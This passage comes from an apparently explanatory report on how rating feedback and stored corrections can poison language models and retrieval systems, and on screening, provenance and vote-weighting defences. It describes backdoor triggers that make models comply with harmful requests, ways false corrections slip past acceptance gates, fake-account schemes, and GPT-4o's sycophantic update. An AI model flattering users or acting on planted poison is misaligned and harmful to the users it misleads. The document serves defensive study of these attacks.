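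*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) found a similar gap between choosing and generating in a test where the attacker supplied whole training pairs. The attack poisoned 10% of the DPO training pairs so that the model would express a negative view of AI whenever the subject came up. Two models learned to favour the poisoned answer in almost every poisoned pair, but this preference only partly carried over to the answers they generated for new prompts. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, but both can still be unlikely compared with other answers the model might give. A multiple-choice test similarly shows which of two given sentences the model favours, but not what it would write to a customer with a broken connection.

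### Why the count can matter more than the share

In the test with financial news, honest ratings mostly failed to offset a much smaller number of false ones. After the researchers mixed 100 poisoned examples with 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false news in 73% of the multiple-choice questions.

They hypothesize that the poisoned examples all push the model in the same direction, while clean examples on other subjects push it in unrelated directions. A thousand honest ratings of recipes and travel plans would therefore do little to cancel the false ratings about the S&P 500.

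Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern on a much larger scale in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch and planted documents in the training text that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every model size, 250 documents were enough but 100 were not, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-parameter model's training text.

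The pattern also held in fine-tuning, the later stage that is closer to training on ratings. With a given number of poisoned examples, the attack worked about equally well whether there were 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, GPT-3.5-turbo complied with harmful requests over 80% of the time when the trigger was present.

Unlike someone with only a thumbs button, these attackers could write the training examples freely. They also used a trigger that honest text almost never contains, so the clean data didn't counteract the poisoned examples. Honest customers often ask questions like "My connection keeps dropping" and rate the answers, and those ratings could counteract an attacker's. The clean examples in *LLM Hypnosis* also came from a general collection, so the test doesn't show what would happen if hundreds of honest users had rated answers about the S&P 500.

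In theory, such ratings would help. Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that when people disagree about which of two answers is better, KTO moves the model towards the majority's choice, provided that good and bad ratings have equal weight. This protects the truth on popular questions, but on an obscure one the attacker may well supply most of the ratings. A model trained with DPO can continue to favour the minority's answer if the original model strongly preferred it. With the common setting $\beta=0.1$ and 60% of the ratings false, the trained model still favours the true answer if the original model favoured it by more than about 58 to 1.

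The risk probably depends on how many ratings the attacker submits on a subject compared with everyone else, as it did for the facts in EvoRAG. Someone with a few dozen accounts could easily submit a hundred ratings, unless the operator limits how much each account counts.

An attacker may not need to rate anything. *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) studied systems that collect users' questions and score the model's answers with a reward model. The malicious users supplied only questions, designed to elicit toxic answers that the reward model would still score highly. When these questions made up 1% of the data, the trained model's toxicity score was up to twice as high whenever a chosen word appeared.

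Later training may undo some of the harm. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a planted behaviour, though the speed varied with how they had planted it.

### When honest ratings changed ChatGPT

Ratings have already helped make a widely used model behave worse, without any attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, encouraged their doubts and anger, and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

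OpenAI had added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes, including some to memory and fresher data. Its early assessment was that these changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that the ratings had probably made things worse because users sometimes prefer an agreeable answer. OpenAI didn't say that the ratings caused the problem, and it didn't separate their effect from that of the other changes.

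The checks before release are more relevant to an attack. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. OpenAI's user trials partly measure success by thumbs ratings, the same kind of data that had gone into training, so they can hardly reveal that people are rewarding the wrong thing.

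OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday, changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday to reduce the harm, and began a rollback on Monday that took about a day. That response was quick, but flattery shows up in millions of conversations, and people would have far fewer chances to notice that a model had learned one false claim about one router.

Meta's experiment with heart reactions caused smaller problems. When Han and colleagues gave the hearts a large weight in training, users left 28% more of them, but the model's helpfulness score fell by 16%. The model also began adding needless goodbyes. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, apparently because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. With a third of the weight, hearts rose by 9.7% and helpfulness fell by only 4%. Giving ratings a small weight would presumably also limit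 a dishonest rater's influence, but the model would learn less from everyone else.

### If the model also retrieves documents

*LLM Hypnosis* tested models without a retriever. They answered from their weights alone, whereas the router company's model receives five passages with each question. The attack's effects on a RAG system must therefore be inferred from these results and from how such systems are built.

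Suppose false ratings have trained the language model to recommend switching off the firewall, and the company deletes the old staff reply that contains this advice. Deleting the reply would be enough if the attacker had only moved it up the search results. But the trained model can still produce the advice with no document behind it, and anyone who checks the passages the model received may find that all of them are accurate. To remove the effect, the company has to change the model again or go back to an earlier version, as OpenAI did.

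Retrieval may also help protect the company. The trained falsehoods rarely appeared in open-ended answers even without retrieved passages, and an accurate article about firmware in the prompt should make the model even less likely to repeat one. This protection would be weaker when the retriever finds nothing useful and the model has to answer from its training.

It could also fail when the passages disagree. If the prompt contains both the firmware article and the firewall reply, the model must choose between two answers, much like in the multiple-choice test, where the attack worked best. An attacker who can get a false correction stored and can also rate answers might use the ratings to train the model to choose it.

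In a RAG system, the training example would presumably include the retrieved passages along with the question. Someone who keeps approving answers that contradict the passages could also teach the model to pay less attention to passages in general, which would affect questions the attacker had never thought about. The experiments did not test this possibility.

Training the reranker on ratings carries different risks. *DMA* trains the reranker, but not the language model, in an assistant run by a large telecommunications and cloud company. It learns from votes on single documents, actions such as copying an answer or asking for a new one, and comparisons between answers based on different lists of documents. Once about 500 new pieces of feedback have passed a confidence filter, it updates the reranker, which takes about ten minutes. In a trial lasting several months, the share of sessions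 without a dissatisfied user, as judged by a language model, rose from 62% to 77%.

If honest feedback can improve the results that much, dishonest feedback could presumably do real damage. A hundred false ratings that got through the filter would make up a fifth of the new feedback in one update. The damage could spread beyond the documents the attacker rated, because DMA's final ranker scores each document from its retrieval features and keeps no tally of its votes. If one of those features distinguished staff replies from official articles, praise for the firewall reply might teach the ranker to favour staff replies in general, and deleting the reply would not remove that preference.

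But a reranker can only reorder what is in the knowledge base. Once the firewall reply is deleted, a badly trained reranker can't return it, while a badly trained language model can still generate the same advice from its weights. This makes the reranker safer to train on ratings.

It also doesn't need to learn every ten minutes. In *DMA*, updating it weekly instead lowered satisfaction by only 1.33 percentage points, though the loss was larger in weeks when the company released new products. For most of the year, an operator could spend several days checking the feedback before training on it and keep nearly all of the benefit.

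## Screening feedback before it is used

If the router company stores one false correction about firewalls, every customer who asks about dropped connections may receive it until someone deletes it. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) measured the harm a small amount of accepted text can do, using an AI assistant's memory of long chat histories and 120 questions about them. For each question, Karunanidhi added three short exchanges that gave a wrong answer in ordinary language, which made up about 1.2% of the memory. The assistant's accuracy fell from 85.0% to 30.0%, and a false exchange was the top search result for every question.

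An operator can try to screen out poisoned feedback before the system uses it. The published checks are fairly good at removing vague comments and obvious attacks, but bad at catching plain, specific lies.

### Is it specific enough to use?

Much of the feedback that users send is too vague to store. The correction software that Hazoom and colleagues run first uses GPT-5.2 to filter out feedback without enough concrete information to write a reusable fact. In a sample of 5,000 pieces from live use, the filter passed 42.3% of the feedback on the question-answering assistant and 21.5% of the feedback on the support-ticket assistant. To check the filter, two people labelled 200 pieces of feedback, and a third settled their disagreements. The filter matched the final labels 96.7% of the time.

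That figure measures the labellers' agreement on whether a comment contained enough information for a reusable entry, not on whether the information was true. A comment such as "On the new model, switching off the firewall stops the connection dropping" would pass easily whether or not it was true, but an honest "this didn't help" would be rejected.

The filter may increase the attacker's share of the remaining feedback. Suppose that 1% of the feedback is malicious and all of it is specific enough to pass the filter, because the attacker wants it stored. If the filter keeps 42.3% of the honest feedback, the malicious share rises to 2.3%. If it keeps only 21.5%, the malicious share rises to 4.5%. The filter is still useful for keeping comments like "not helpful" out of the knowledge base, but it does not improve security.

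### Is it supported by evidence?

Chinthala's Bidirectional RAG saves its own answers for later retrieval only if they pass three checks. This is the most fully specified acceptance gate for write-back.

The first is grounding. An entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another, compares each sentence of the answer with each retrieved document. The gate takes the best match for each sentence and averages them:

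$$\mathrm{grounding}=\frac{e_1+e_2+\dots+e_n}{n},\qquad e_i=\max_{d\in X}P(d\text{ implies }s_i)$$

Here $s_1,\dots,s_n$ are the sentences of the answer $y$, $X$ is the set of retrieved documents, and $e_i$ is the best match for sentence $s_i$. The average must be at least 0.65.

Next, the gate computes the share of the answer's citations that point to documents the system really retrieved:

$$\mathrm{attribution}(y,X)=\frac{|\mathrm{citations}(y)\cap \mathrm{IDs}(X)|}{|\mathrm{citations}(y)|}$$

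This catches invented references. It doesn't test whether a cited document supports the claim, and Chinthala gives no minimum score.

Finally, the answer must differ from everything already in the knowledge base $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\mathrm{novelty}(y,\mathcal{D})=1-\max_{d\in\mathcal{D}}\mathrm{sim}(y,d)\geq 0.10$$

where sim is the similarity of the two embeddings. An answer with a similarity above 0.90 to any stored document therefore counts as a duplicate.

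Chinthala compared this gate with saving every answer and with saving none, on four question collections with three runs each:

| What the system saved | Documents added | Coverage | Citation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 20.3% | 58.3% |
| Every answer | 500 | 70.5% | 16.8% |
| Answers that passed the gate | 140 | 40.6% | 33.0% |

Coverage is the share of questions for which the retriever found a document within a set distance. The gate kept about 40% of the coverage gain from unfiltered write-back while adding 28% as many documents. Citation F1 combines the share of citations that were correct with the share of correct citations that the answer included. It was higher than with unfiltered write-back but much lower than with no write-back, so even filtered answers seem to have made the knowledge base harder to cite correctly.

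Coverage is also weak evidence of safety, because a false answer can be as close to a question as a true one. The study included no attacker and didn't report a hallucination rate, although Chinthala's problem statement sets a limit on hallucinations. For grounding, the results table records only whether the system ran the check ("yes" or "no").

The formulas show how a false answer could pass. Say the router assistant writes five sentences about dropped connections. Four describe the firmware update accurately and score 0.80 each. The fifth tells the customer to switch off the firewall and scores 0.05. The average is

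$$\frac{4\times 0.80+0.05}{5}=0.65$$

which is exactly enough. Requiring every sentence to reach 0.65 would fix this, though it would presumably reject more honest answers too.

That fix wouldn't help if one of the retrieved documents is already poisoned. A sentence that repeats the firewall advice from such a document might score 0.95, and its citation would be real. The formula uses only the best match, so four other documents that recommend leaving the firewall on can't lower the score.

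The novelty check could then protect the false answer. "Switch the firewall off" and "leave the firewall on" share a subject and much of their wording, so their embeddings may be very similar. If the similarity is above 0.90 and the system stored the false answer first, it will reject the true one as a duplicate.

Grounding works even less well for users' corrections than for the system's own answers. The most valuable corrections address what the documents get wrong or leave out, so no document will support them. An operator who requires support from the existing knowledge base will mostly accept unnecessary corrections.

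### Does it contradict trusted documents?

A more lenient gate could accept unsupported feedback and reject only feedback that contradicts a trusted document. This looks like a small change, because entailment models also estimate the probability of a contradiction.

Entailment models can be very poor at detecting contradictions. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reports that a widely used model gave contradiction scores of about 0.99 both to real contradictions and to texts that were merely about different things. A filter that uses this score might reject an honest correction about power adapters because the model scores it as contradicting an article about firmware. The system in the paper therefore ignores the contradiction score and uses only the entailment score.

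Yingyan He's 2026 thesis, *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested a defence for a system that answers questions about UK building rules. One layer of the defence compared each answer with the evidence it cited. In the main tests, this layer never found a contradiction, only statements it couldn't confirm. It still stopped most of the attacks, because the system withheld any answer the layer couldn't confirm. Every version of the defence with this layer refused 69% to 80% of the poisoned questions, and the layer reduced accuracy by up to 74 percentage points when there was no attack. The layer checked answers, not feedback, but a feedback gate with the same rule would reject nearly everything, and its operator might mistake this for good detection.

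A language model can also check feedback for contradictions with its own knowledge. *TRIS* (2026) describes a three-layer filter whose last layer does this with GPT-3.5-turbo. On ten questions about events after the model's training, this layer abstained every time. It dropped none of the 50 clean documents, and the other two layers, which don't rely on the model's knowledge, removed all 30 poisoned ones. Current models have far more knowledge, but none has the details of a router that went on sale last week, and customers are especially likely to send corrections about a new product.

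A conflict with a trusted document is a good reason to send a correction to a reviewer but not to delete it, because honest corrections also contradict existing documents. Even a perfect contradiction detector would flag both CorruptRAG's planted texts, which call the true answer outdated, and an honest customer's report that a manual is old. It would also miss some poison. Kumar and Sahaym (2026), in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, mention another attack that words its poison as an update that contradicts nothing. The firewall advice wouldn't contradict a help article either if none discusses firewalls.

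When the system answers a question, the gate in *Cordon-MAS* (2026) applies a stricter standard, treating the evidence for a claim as insufficient if only one document supports it. This would stop a single correction, whether false or honest, from determining an answer. An attacker with a second account could still get around the rule by submitting the same claim twice in different words.

### What a scan of the text can miss

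Operators can also scan incoming text for signs of an attack. The assistant in Karunanidhi's test checked the text's format, searched it for secrets such as passwords, matched it against known attack phrases, and had a language model classify it. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the classifier, the scan caught 83.2% of a collection of hidden instructions and wrongly flagged 3.5% of a set of harmless sentences that contained suspicious words. The search for secrets caught 62% of the hidden instructions by itself, because many of them contained text that looked like login details.

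The scan stopped none of the 360 false exchanges. In one of them, the assistant tells a user that he has 15 playlists on Spotify, when he has 20. Nothing in the wording is suspicious, and the scanner could detect the error only if it had the right number. Karunanidhi argues that every check based only on the text has this limit, however good the detector. The argument is convincing for private facts and new products, but weaker for common knowledge, where a capable model may well detect a false claim.

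Screening worked much better in a test in *HEAMS* (2026), where a language model checked memories before storage and again when the agent retrieved them. Across 360 attacks of six types, the share of answers that followed the poison fell from 60% to 11.39%. The attacks included malicious as well as misleading content, so many of them were probably easier to detect than a wrong number of playlists.

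Sunil and colleagues tested a more elaborate defence for agents in January 2026. It gives each new record a trust score between 0 and 1. A guard model rates whether the record's code is safe and relevant to the question. The software then compares the answer with the correct one, can run the code again, and searches for phrases such as "use patient Y instead". Only records with high scores enter memory. Their scores fall as they age, and the agent ignores records whose scores are too low.

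The researchers sent 101 poisoned requests to a hospital agent, using the same model as agent and guard:

| Model | Records scored | Stored | Poisoned records among those stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 151 | 82 | 54 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the defence rejected every record, including legitimate ones, so it kept out the poison but the agent learned nothing. With Gemini, all 82 stored records had a trust score of 1.0, and two thirds of them were poisoned. The later filter had a threshold of 0.5, so it would not have removed any of them. As in MINJA, the attacker's requests gave a plausible reason for using another patient's file, and the guard apparently accepted it. The defence failed even though it could look up the correct answers in the test data, which a live system can't do.

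Trusting records less as they age could also backfire. In the same researchers' attack tests, a few honest records about the patient gave strong protection. Those would usually be older than the attacker's, so the defence would discard them first.

Published results for text filters may also be too optimistic because many of them rely on texts like PoisonedRAG's, which begin with a copy of the target question, as Kumar and Sahaym found. When they deleted only the copied question, 93% of the texts were still retrieved for their target question, but RAGuard, a filter that looks for unusual text, missed 76% of them instead of 19%. An attacker who submits a correction may not need to copy the question either, so filters that perform well against PoisonedRAG could do badly on corrections.

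### Who sent it?

The source of a correction can help an operator screen it even when the wording doesn't. A thumbs-up has no wording, so its source is most of what the operator can check.

Zahn and Chana's *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tested a gate that relies mainly on the source's reputation. The researchers started with 10 correct facts from sources such as peer-reviewed publications and 40 misleading items from unreliable ones. With all 50 in the store, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 13.3% of questions correctly. The gate let in only 12 to 14 items, including all the correct facts, and accuracy rose to 100%. But the researchers had given the true facts good sources and the misleading items bad ones, so reputation alone was almost enough to tell them apart. The test can't show what happens when an attacker hijacks an account with a good history.

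Even so, their gate usefully archives rejected items instead of deleting them, so an operator can restore an honest correction he rejected by mistake.

An operator can also let untrusted text in but rank it lower. Karunanidhi's assistant did this by adding a bonus for trust to the similarity score. Leaving out some smaller terms, the score of a stored text $m$ for a question $q$ is

$$w_s\,\mathrm{sim}(q,m)+w_t\,\tau(m)$$

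where $\tau$ is 0.7 for the user's own conversations and 0 for text from untrusted sources. An untrusted text stays below a trusted one only if its advantage in similarity is less than $0.7\,w_t/w_s$. With the original weights, $w_t=0.15$ and $w_s=0.60$, that margin is 0.175. The false exchanges reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32, so the bonus was too small to matter. Karunanidhi then raised $w_t$ to 0.35 and lowered $w_s$ to 0.45, which widened the margin to 0.544. This was the accuracy on the 120 questions:

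| Contents of the memory | Source ignored | Original weights | Higher trust weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| False exchanges were the only untrusted text | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False exchanges plus much more harmless untrusted text | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| No false exchanges, but the true answers came from untrusted sources | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

The 70.0% overstates how well the defence works, because the harmless untrusted text never contained an answer, and hiding it also removed distractions. The bottom row is the most relevant to feedback. With the higher weight, the search returned no passage containing a true answer for any of the 120 questions. The assistant usually said it didn't know, which is better than repeating a lie, but the stored answers had become useless. A customer's correction also comes from an untrusted source and is often the only text with the right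 answer, so under these weights the router company could collect thousands of honest corrections and almost never use them.

Karunanidhi suggests limiting how much of the retrieved text can come from untrusted sources, but hasn't tested this. The router company, for example, might allow only one customer correction among the five passages. An honest correction could still reach the model, but so could a false one, and the CorruptRAG attack succeeded in most cases with only one text.

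The software has to track where text came from, whatever rule the operator chooses. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, describes an agent that reads a malicious web page and saves a note about it in its own words. Weeks later, the note looks like the agent's own knowledge, and a check on its content finds nothing wrong. Correction software that rewrites customers' comments as help articles can hide their origin in the same way. Louck proposes labeling text with its origin when the system first writes it and keeping that label through every later rewrite. With write-back, an answer that draws on a customer's correction would then also count as customer content.

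Tracking sources can inconvenience honest users. *Ask, Forget, Repair* (2026) found that when an agent merged trusted and untrusted entries, it began to treat things the user had told it directly as untrusted, and asked for them again. FLARE merges similar comments, so it could have the same problem if it tracked their sources.

*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) sets the trust in a text to the lower of two scores, one for its source and one for its content. If customers' text has a source score of 0.4, a persuasive lie that gets 1.0 from the guard model still ends up at 0.4. With a storage threshold of 0.5, this rule would have kept all 54 poisoned records out of Sunil and colleagues' agent, but it would also have kept out every honest record from an ordinary user.

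A system can also store what a customer wrote as that customer's claim. The entry would read "one customer reports that switching off the firewall helped" rather than "switch off the firewall". In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a system whose memory recorded other people's statements this way never repeated a planted claim as fact in 42 trials. The test was small, but the method takes little effort and doesn't require the operator to know whether the claim is true. It would be less effective if the model dropped the words "one customer reports" from its answer.

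### How many alarms are false?

Even a filter that catches most poison can produce mainly false alarms, because most feedback is honest. As an illustration, suppose the router company receives 10,000 corrections and 1% of them are poisoned. Its filter catches 90% of the poisoned ones and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 90 | 10 | 100 |
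| Honest | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 585 | 9,415 | 10,000 |

Only 15% of the corrections the filter flags are poisoned. If the company deletes everything flagged, it loses more than five honest corrections for each poisoned one it stops. The filter also misses 10 poisoned corrections. These make up only 0.1% of the accepted corrections, but each could mislead everyone who asks the question it targets.

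This calculation depends heavily on the false-alarm rate, but Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences against RAG poisoning and found that 12 did not include one for the threshold in use.

Measured false-alarm rates vary a lot. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested defences for agent memory on ordinary conversations that contained no attacks. One defence, a language model that screened each message before storage, blocked 0.4% of messages. At that rate, the router company's filter would produce about 40 false alarms instead of 495, and most of its alerts would be real. But Bhowmik didn't test whether the screen caught any attacks, and a screen that rarely raises an alarm may also miss most of them.

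Screening the same memories at retrieval worked less well. The model rejected 2.2% of the memories it screened, which removed at least one memory from 14.9% of questions. A reviewer examined 50 of these rejections and found only two justified. Bhowmik suggests this was probably because the model was given a short fragment without the question or the original message, and had to judge it again each time it was retrieved. Accuracy barely changed because most of the rejected memories weren't needed for the answer, so an operator who tracked only accuracy wouldn't have noticed the mistaken rejections.

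At the other extreme, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a detector for *Bounded Provisional Visibility*. It caught 125 of 128 poisoned texts of the kind they designed it to catch, but only 4 of 64 that ended in more natural prose. It also rejected 65 of 320 clean texts, or 20%. At that rate, the router company's alerts would include about 2,000 honest corrections.

### Holding feedback until someone has checked it

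If the company sends flagged corrections to a person instead of deleting them, false alarms take time to review, but the valid corrections aren't lost. At five minutes each, 585 alerts would take about 49 hours to review, compared with 833 hours for all 10,000 corrections. The reviewer would not see the 10 poisoned corrections that the filter missed. A reviewer who finds that five out of six alerts are harmless may also start approving them without much thought.

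The company also has to decide whether a correction should be visible while it waits. Xu and colleagues compared four policies in a system that keeps adding documents while people search it, with an automatic checker that had fallen several seconds behind. They counted how often searches returned poisoned text:

| Policy | Poisoned results (median) |
|---|---|
| Publish everything without a check | 49 |
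| Publish at once and remove poison when the checker finds it | 34 |
| Publish at once, but hide anything unchecked after one second | 7 |
| Check first, then publish | 0 |

The checker made no mistakes in this comparison. Checking text before making it visible delayed clean text by 6.3 seconds. With the one-second limit, clean text appeared almost immediately, but all of it disappeared when the limit expired, typically for about five seconds. The limit worked only because a separate timer enforced it, since expired items that have to wait in the checker's queue stay visible for as long as the queue is delayed.

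The compromise is much less attractive when review is slow, and a person can take two days to review a correction. A one-second limit would hide nearly every correction before anyone reviewed it, which is almost the same as holding it from the start. A two-day limit would let the firewall advice circulate for up to two days. The choice is therefore usually between publishing a correction unchecked and holding it until someone reviews it, which adds the whole wait to the correction lag.

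A rough calculation can help with this choice. Let $p$ be the chance that a correction is poisoned, $H$ the harm that a poisoned one does per day, and $B$ the benefit of an honest one per day. If the reviewer always spots the poison, holding is better when

$$pH>(1-p)B$$

With $p$ at 1%, holding a correction is justified only if a false one would do more than 99 times as much harm as a true one does good. The wrong colour for a status light would not do that much harm, but advice that exposes a customer's home network might. It therefore seems sensible to hold corrections that affect security, payments or safety, and to publish harmless ones sooner. The attacker might disguise a dangerous correction as a trivial one, so the rule should depend on what the customer would do after reading the correction, not on how the sender labelled it.

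In Hazoom and colleagues' software, each entry awaiting approval keeps the original comment, the question that prompted it, the time, and the name of the person responsible for it, so the reviewer can check more than the rewritten text. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a similar approach for agents, VerificAgent, in which people audit new memories before the system commits them to a fixed set.

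Reviewers can't rely on how a correction sounds. In Yingyan He's tests, poisoning lowered accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of strongly confident answers fell by only 4.3 points. The reviewer at the router company needs to know the product or be able to test the advice. The reviewer could turn off the firewall on a spare router to see whether the connection improves, but would also have to know why the firewall was on.

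## Limiting how much any one rater counts

A thumbs-up has no text for a filter to inspect, but an operator can still consider who gave it and limit how much it counts relative to other votes. Nobody appears to have tested such limits against dishonest ratings in a RAG system. The closest tests involved assistants whose memory systems treated some sources of text as more reliable than others. The rest of this section draws on work on chatbot leaderboards, crowdsourced fact-checking, online marketplaces and search engines, which applies to RAG only by analogy.

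### When the false votes are a majority

Suppose the router company has an article on connecting a baby monitor without switching off the firewall. Few people ever need it. Three honest customers have given it a thumbs-up, worth +1, and an attacker uses five accounts to give it a thumbs-down, worth −1. The mean is

$$\frac{3-5}{8}=-0.25$$

and a system that drops documents with negative scores, as FLAIR does, would drop the article.

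The usual remedies for bad data are the median, which is the middle vote, and the trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest votes before averaging. Here both make things worse. Giving new accounts less weight does help, if the attacker's accounts are new and the honest ones aren't:

| How the system combines the votes | Three honest, five false | Five honest, three false |
|---|---|---|
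| Mean | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| Trimmed mean (without the two highest and two lowest) | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Median | −1 | 1 |
| Mean, with each false vote weighing 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.79 |

The median and the trimmed mean favour whichever side has more votes, so they protect the article only while attackers are a minority of the people who rated it. With votes of +1 and −1, the median and the mean both turn negative when false votes outnumber honest ones, so using the median doesn't raise the number of false votes the attacker needs.

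A median is more useful when a single rating can be extreme. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, studied ERC-8004, a public registry on three blockchains where almost anyone can rate AI agents. The registry accepts almost any number as a rating, and its built-in summary is a plain mean. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, so one rating of about −155,000 would have brought the mean to zero. An attacker would need about half of the ratings to control a median.

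Capping the scale also stops the single huge rating, but it doesn't protect an agent with few ratings. If $n$ ratings have a mean of $m$ and the highest possible rating is $v_{\max}$, an attacker who wants to raise the mean to $\tau$ needs

$$k=\left\lceil n\,\frac{\tau-m}{v_{\max}-\tau}\right\rceil$$

top ratings. On a 100-point scale, lifting a mean of 80 to 90 takes three false ratings if there are three honest ones, and 300 if there are 300. At a threshold of 90, the median agent in the registry needed only one.

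An attacker can therefore control the ratings on an obscure question with very few accounts, as with the single facts in EvoRAG. On a popular firmware article with 300 honest thumbs-ups, the attacker's five votes would lower the mean from 1 to 0.97, but on the baby monitor article they would make up 62.5% of the total. An operator who relies on an honest majority has to check that each question has one.

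### Making extra accounts expensive

Limiting each account to one vote per article stops a customer from voting repeatedly. Xiong and colleagues found one reviewer who had rated the same agent 1,181 times. If the five thumbs-downs had come from one account, this rule would leave three thumbs-ups and one thumbs-down, for a mean of 0.5. Honest customers lose nothing as long as they can change their vote. But the rule doesn't stop an attacker with five accounts from voting five times.

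How much of an obstacle the accounts are depends on their price. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) sets out the costs for Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by asking visitors which of two anonymous answers they prefer. The attacker's total cost is

$$\left\lceil \frac{N}{m}\right\rceil c_{\text{account}}+N\,c_{\text{action}}+c_{\text{detector}}$$

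where $N$ is the number of actions he needs, $m$ is the number each account may take, and the last term pays for software that recognises which model wrote an answer. With no defences, the whole attack would cost about $440, nearly all of it for that software. A rate limit lowers $m$, a login raises the price of an account, and a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out bots) adds a small charge to every vote, because attackers can pay services to solve them.

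Rate limits help when the attack needs many votes. In simulations on the site's past votes, moving the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 false votes. Moving a model near the bottom up four places took only 381, partly because it had far fewer honest votes. For the baby monitor article, $N$ is five, with one vote from each account, so a limit of ten ratings a day wouldn't slow the attacker. The paper suggests the median number of queries per user as a possible limit, which would restrict the busier half of honest users. A support assistant could set a much looser limit, since most of its customers rate nothing.

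Verifying identity makes each account more expensive to create. Most people already have an email address or a phone number, so they pay nothing more, though some may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. The router company could also allow only one vote per router, checked by serial number. An attacker would then need five routers, or five stolen serial numbers, to cast five votes. This still wouldn't stop an insider or someone who had hijacked customers' accounts, and it would shut out an honest person using a borrowed router.

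Ratings under ERC-8004 are nearly free, typically costing between 0.3 and 5.5 cents depending on the blockchain. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) calculates ratings from payments instead. A provider's rating depends on chains of payments that connect the provider to a network the buyer already trusts. The researchers used records of 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million, and simulated attacks on 813 buyers. Manipulating the ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent in total, which made it about 23 times harder than with the standard method of comparing buyers with similar histories.

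Support questions are usually free, so the router company has no such record of payments. The nearest equivalent is the purchase of the router. A buyer with no history would presumably also benefit little from Anduin, because there is no trusted network to start from.

### Giving some raters more weight

With a weight of 0.2 each, the attacker's five new accounts together count as much as one established customer. He would need 16 of them to turn the article's score negative.

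When a product has just gone on sale, all three honest customers are quite likely to have new accounts too. Every vote would then weigh 0.2, and the mean would be −0.25 again. An attacker can also let his accounts age, or hijack old ones.

Some systems weight raters by how often they agree with the outcome. Community Notes, on the social network X, lets volunteers write short notes correcting misleading posts and rate each other's notes. Its software ignores raters who often disagree with the final decisions. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, ran X's published code on simulated ratings from 10,750 raters, some of whom deliberately marked down notes they considered helpful. The filter removed most of these raters when they made up less than about 10% of the total. When they made up about 12% and marked down helpful notes consistently,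 they shifted the consensus that the filter compared them with, even without coordinating, and the system published no helpful notes. The researchers ran only one simulation for each combination of settings, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

The attacker starts with a majority on the baby monitor article. A filter that learned only from articles like this one would classify the three honest customers as unreliable.

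### Agreement between people who usually disagree

Community Notes also requires support from people who tend to disagree about other notes. It predicts the rating that user $u$ gives to note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

where $\mu$ is the average rating, $i_u$ is how generous the user is, and $f_u$ and $f_n$ are positions on a scale of viewpoints that the software learns from past ratings. What remains is $i_n$, the note's helpfulness, and a note normally appears only if this exceeds 0.40. When a thousand people with the same viewpoint praise a note, the formula explains most of their praise by the match between $f_u$ and $f_n$, so $i_n$ stays low.

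This stops a one-sided crowd, but an attacker can make his accounts look diverse, as *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes. The attacker uses the text of existing notes to predict how people with different viewpoints would rate them. He has some accounts rate like one camp and some like the other until the software places them far apart, then has them all rate the same note favorably. In a simulation, 100 such accounts, each casting 100 ratings, spread over most of the range that real users occupy. Among notes with below-median scores and at least ten ratings, up to 10.7% would have needed fewer than ten well-chosen ratings to pass the threshold.

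Several of the researchers work on Community Notes, and X has since changed the algorithm in response. The researchers analysed only the core formula, without X's other protections, such as its detection of groups that rate together. So the 10.7% isn't the share of notes someone could manipulate on X today.

Honest users lose many helpful notes to this protection. In Truong and colleagues' simulations with realistic numbers of ratings and no dishonest raters, the algorithm withheld more than 40% of helpful notes in every condition. When every rater rated every note, it withheld only 1.3%, so much of the loss probably comes from sparse ratings. On X, 7.9% of 1.85 million notes had "helpful" status in January 2025. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) reports that since late 2025 X has run a second model that publishes some notes with fewer ratings.

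The method would be hard to apply to a support assistant, because most customers never rate anything and the few ratings provide little evidence of anyone's viewpoint. It also isn't clear that customers divide into lasting groups with opposing views about routers.

### Finding accounts that work together

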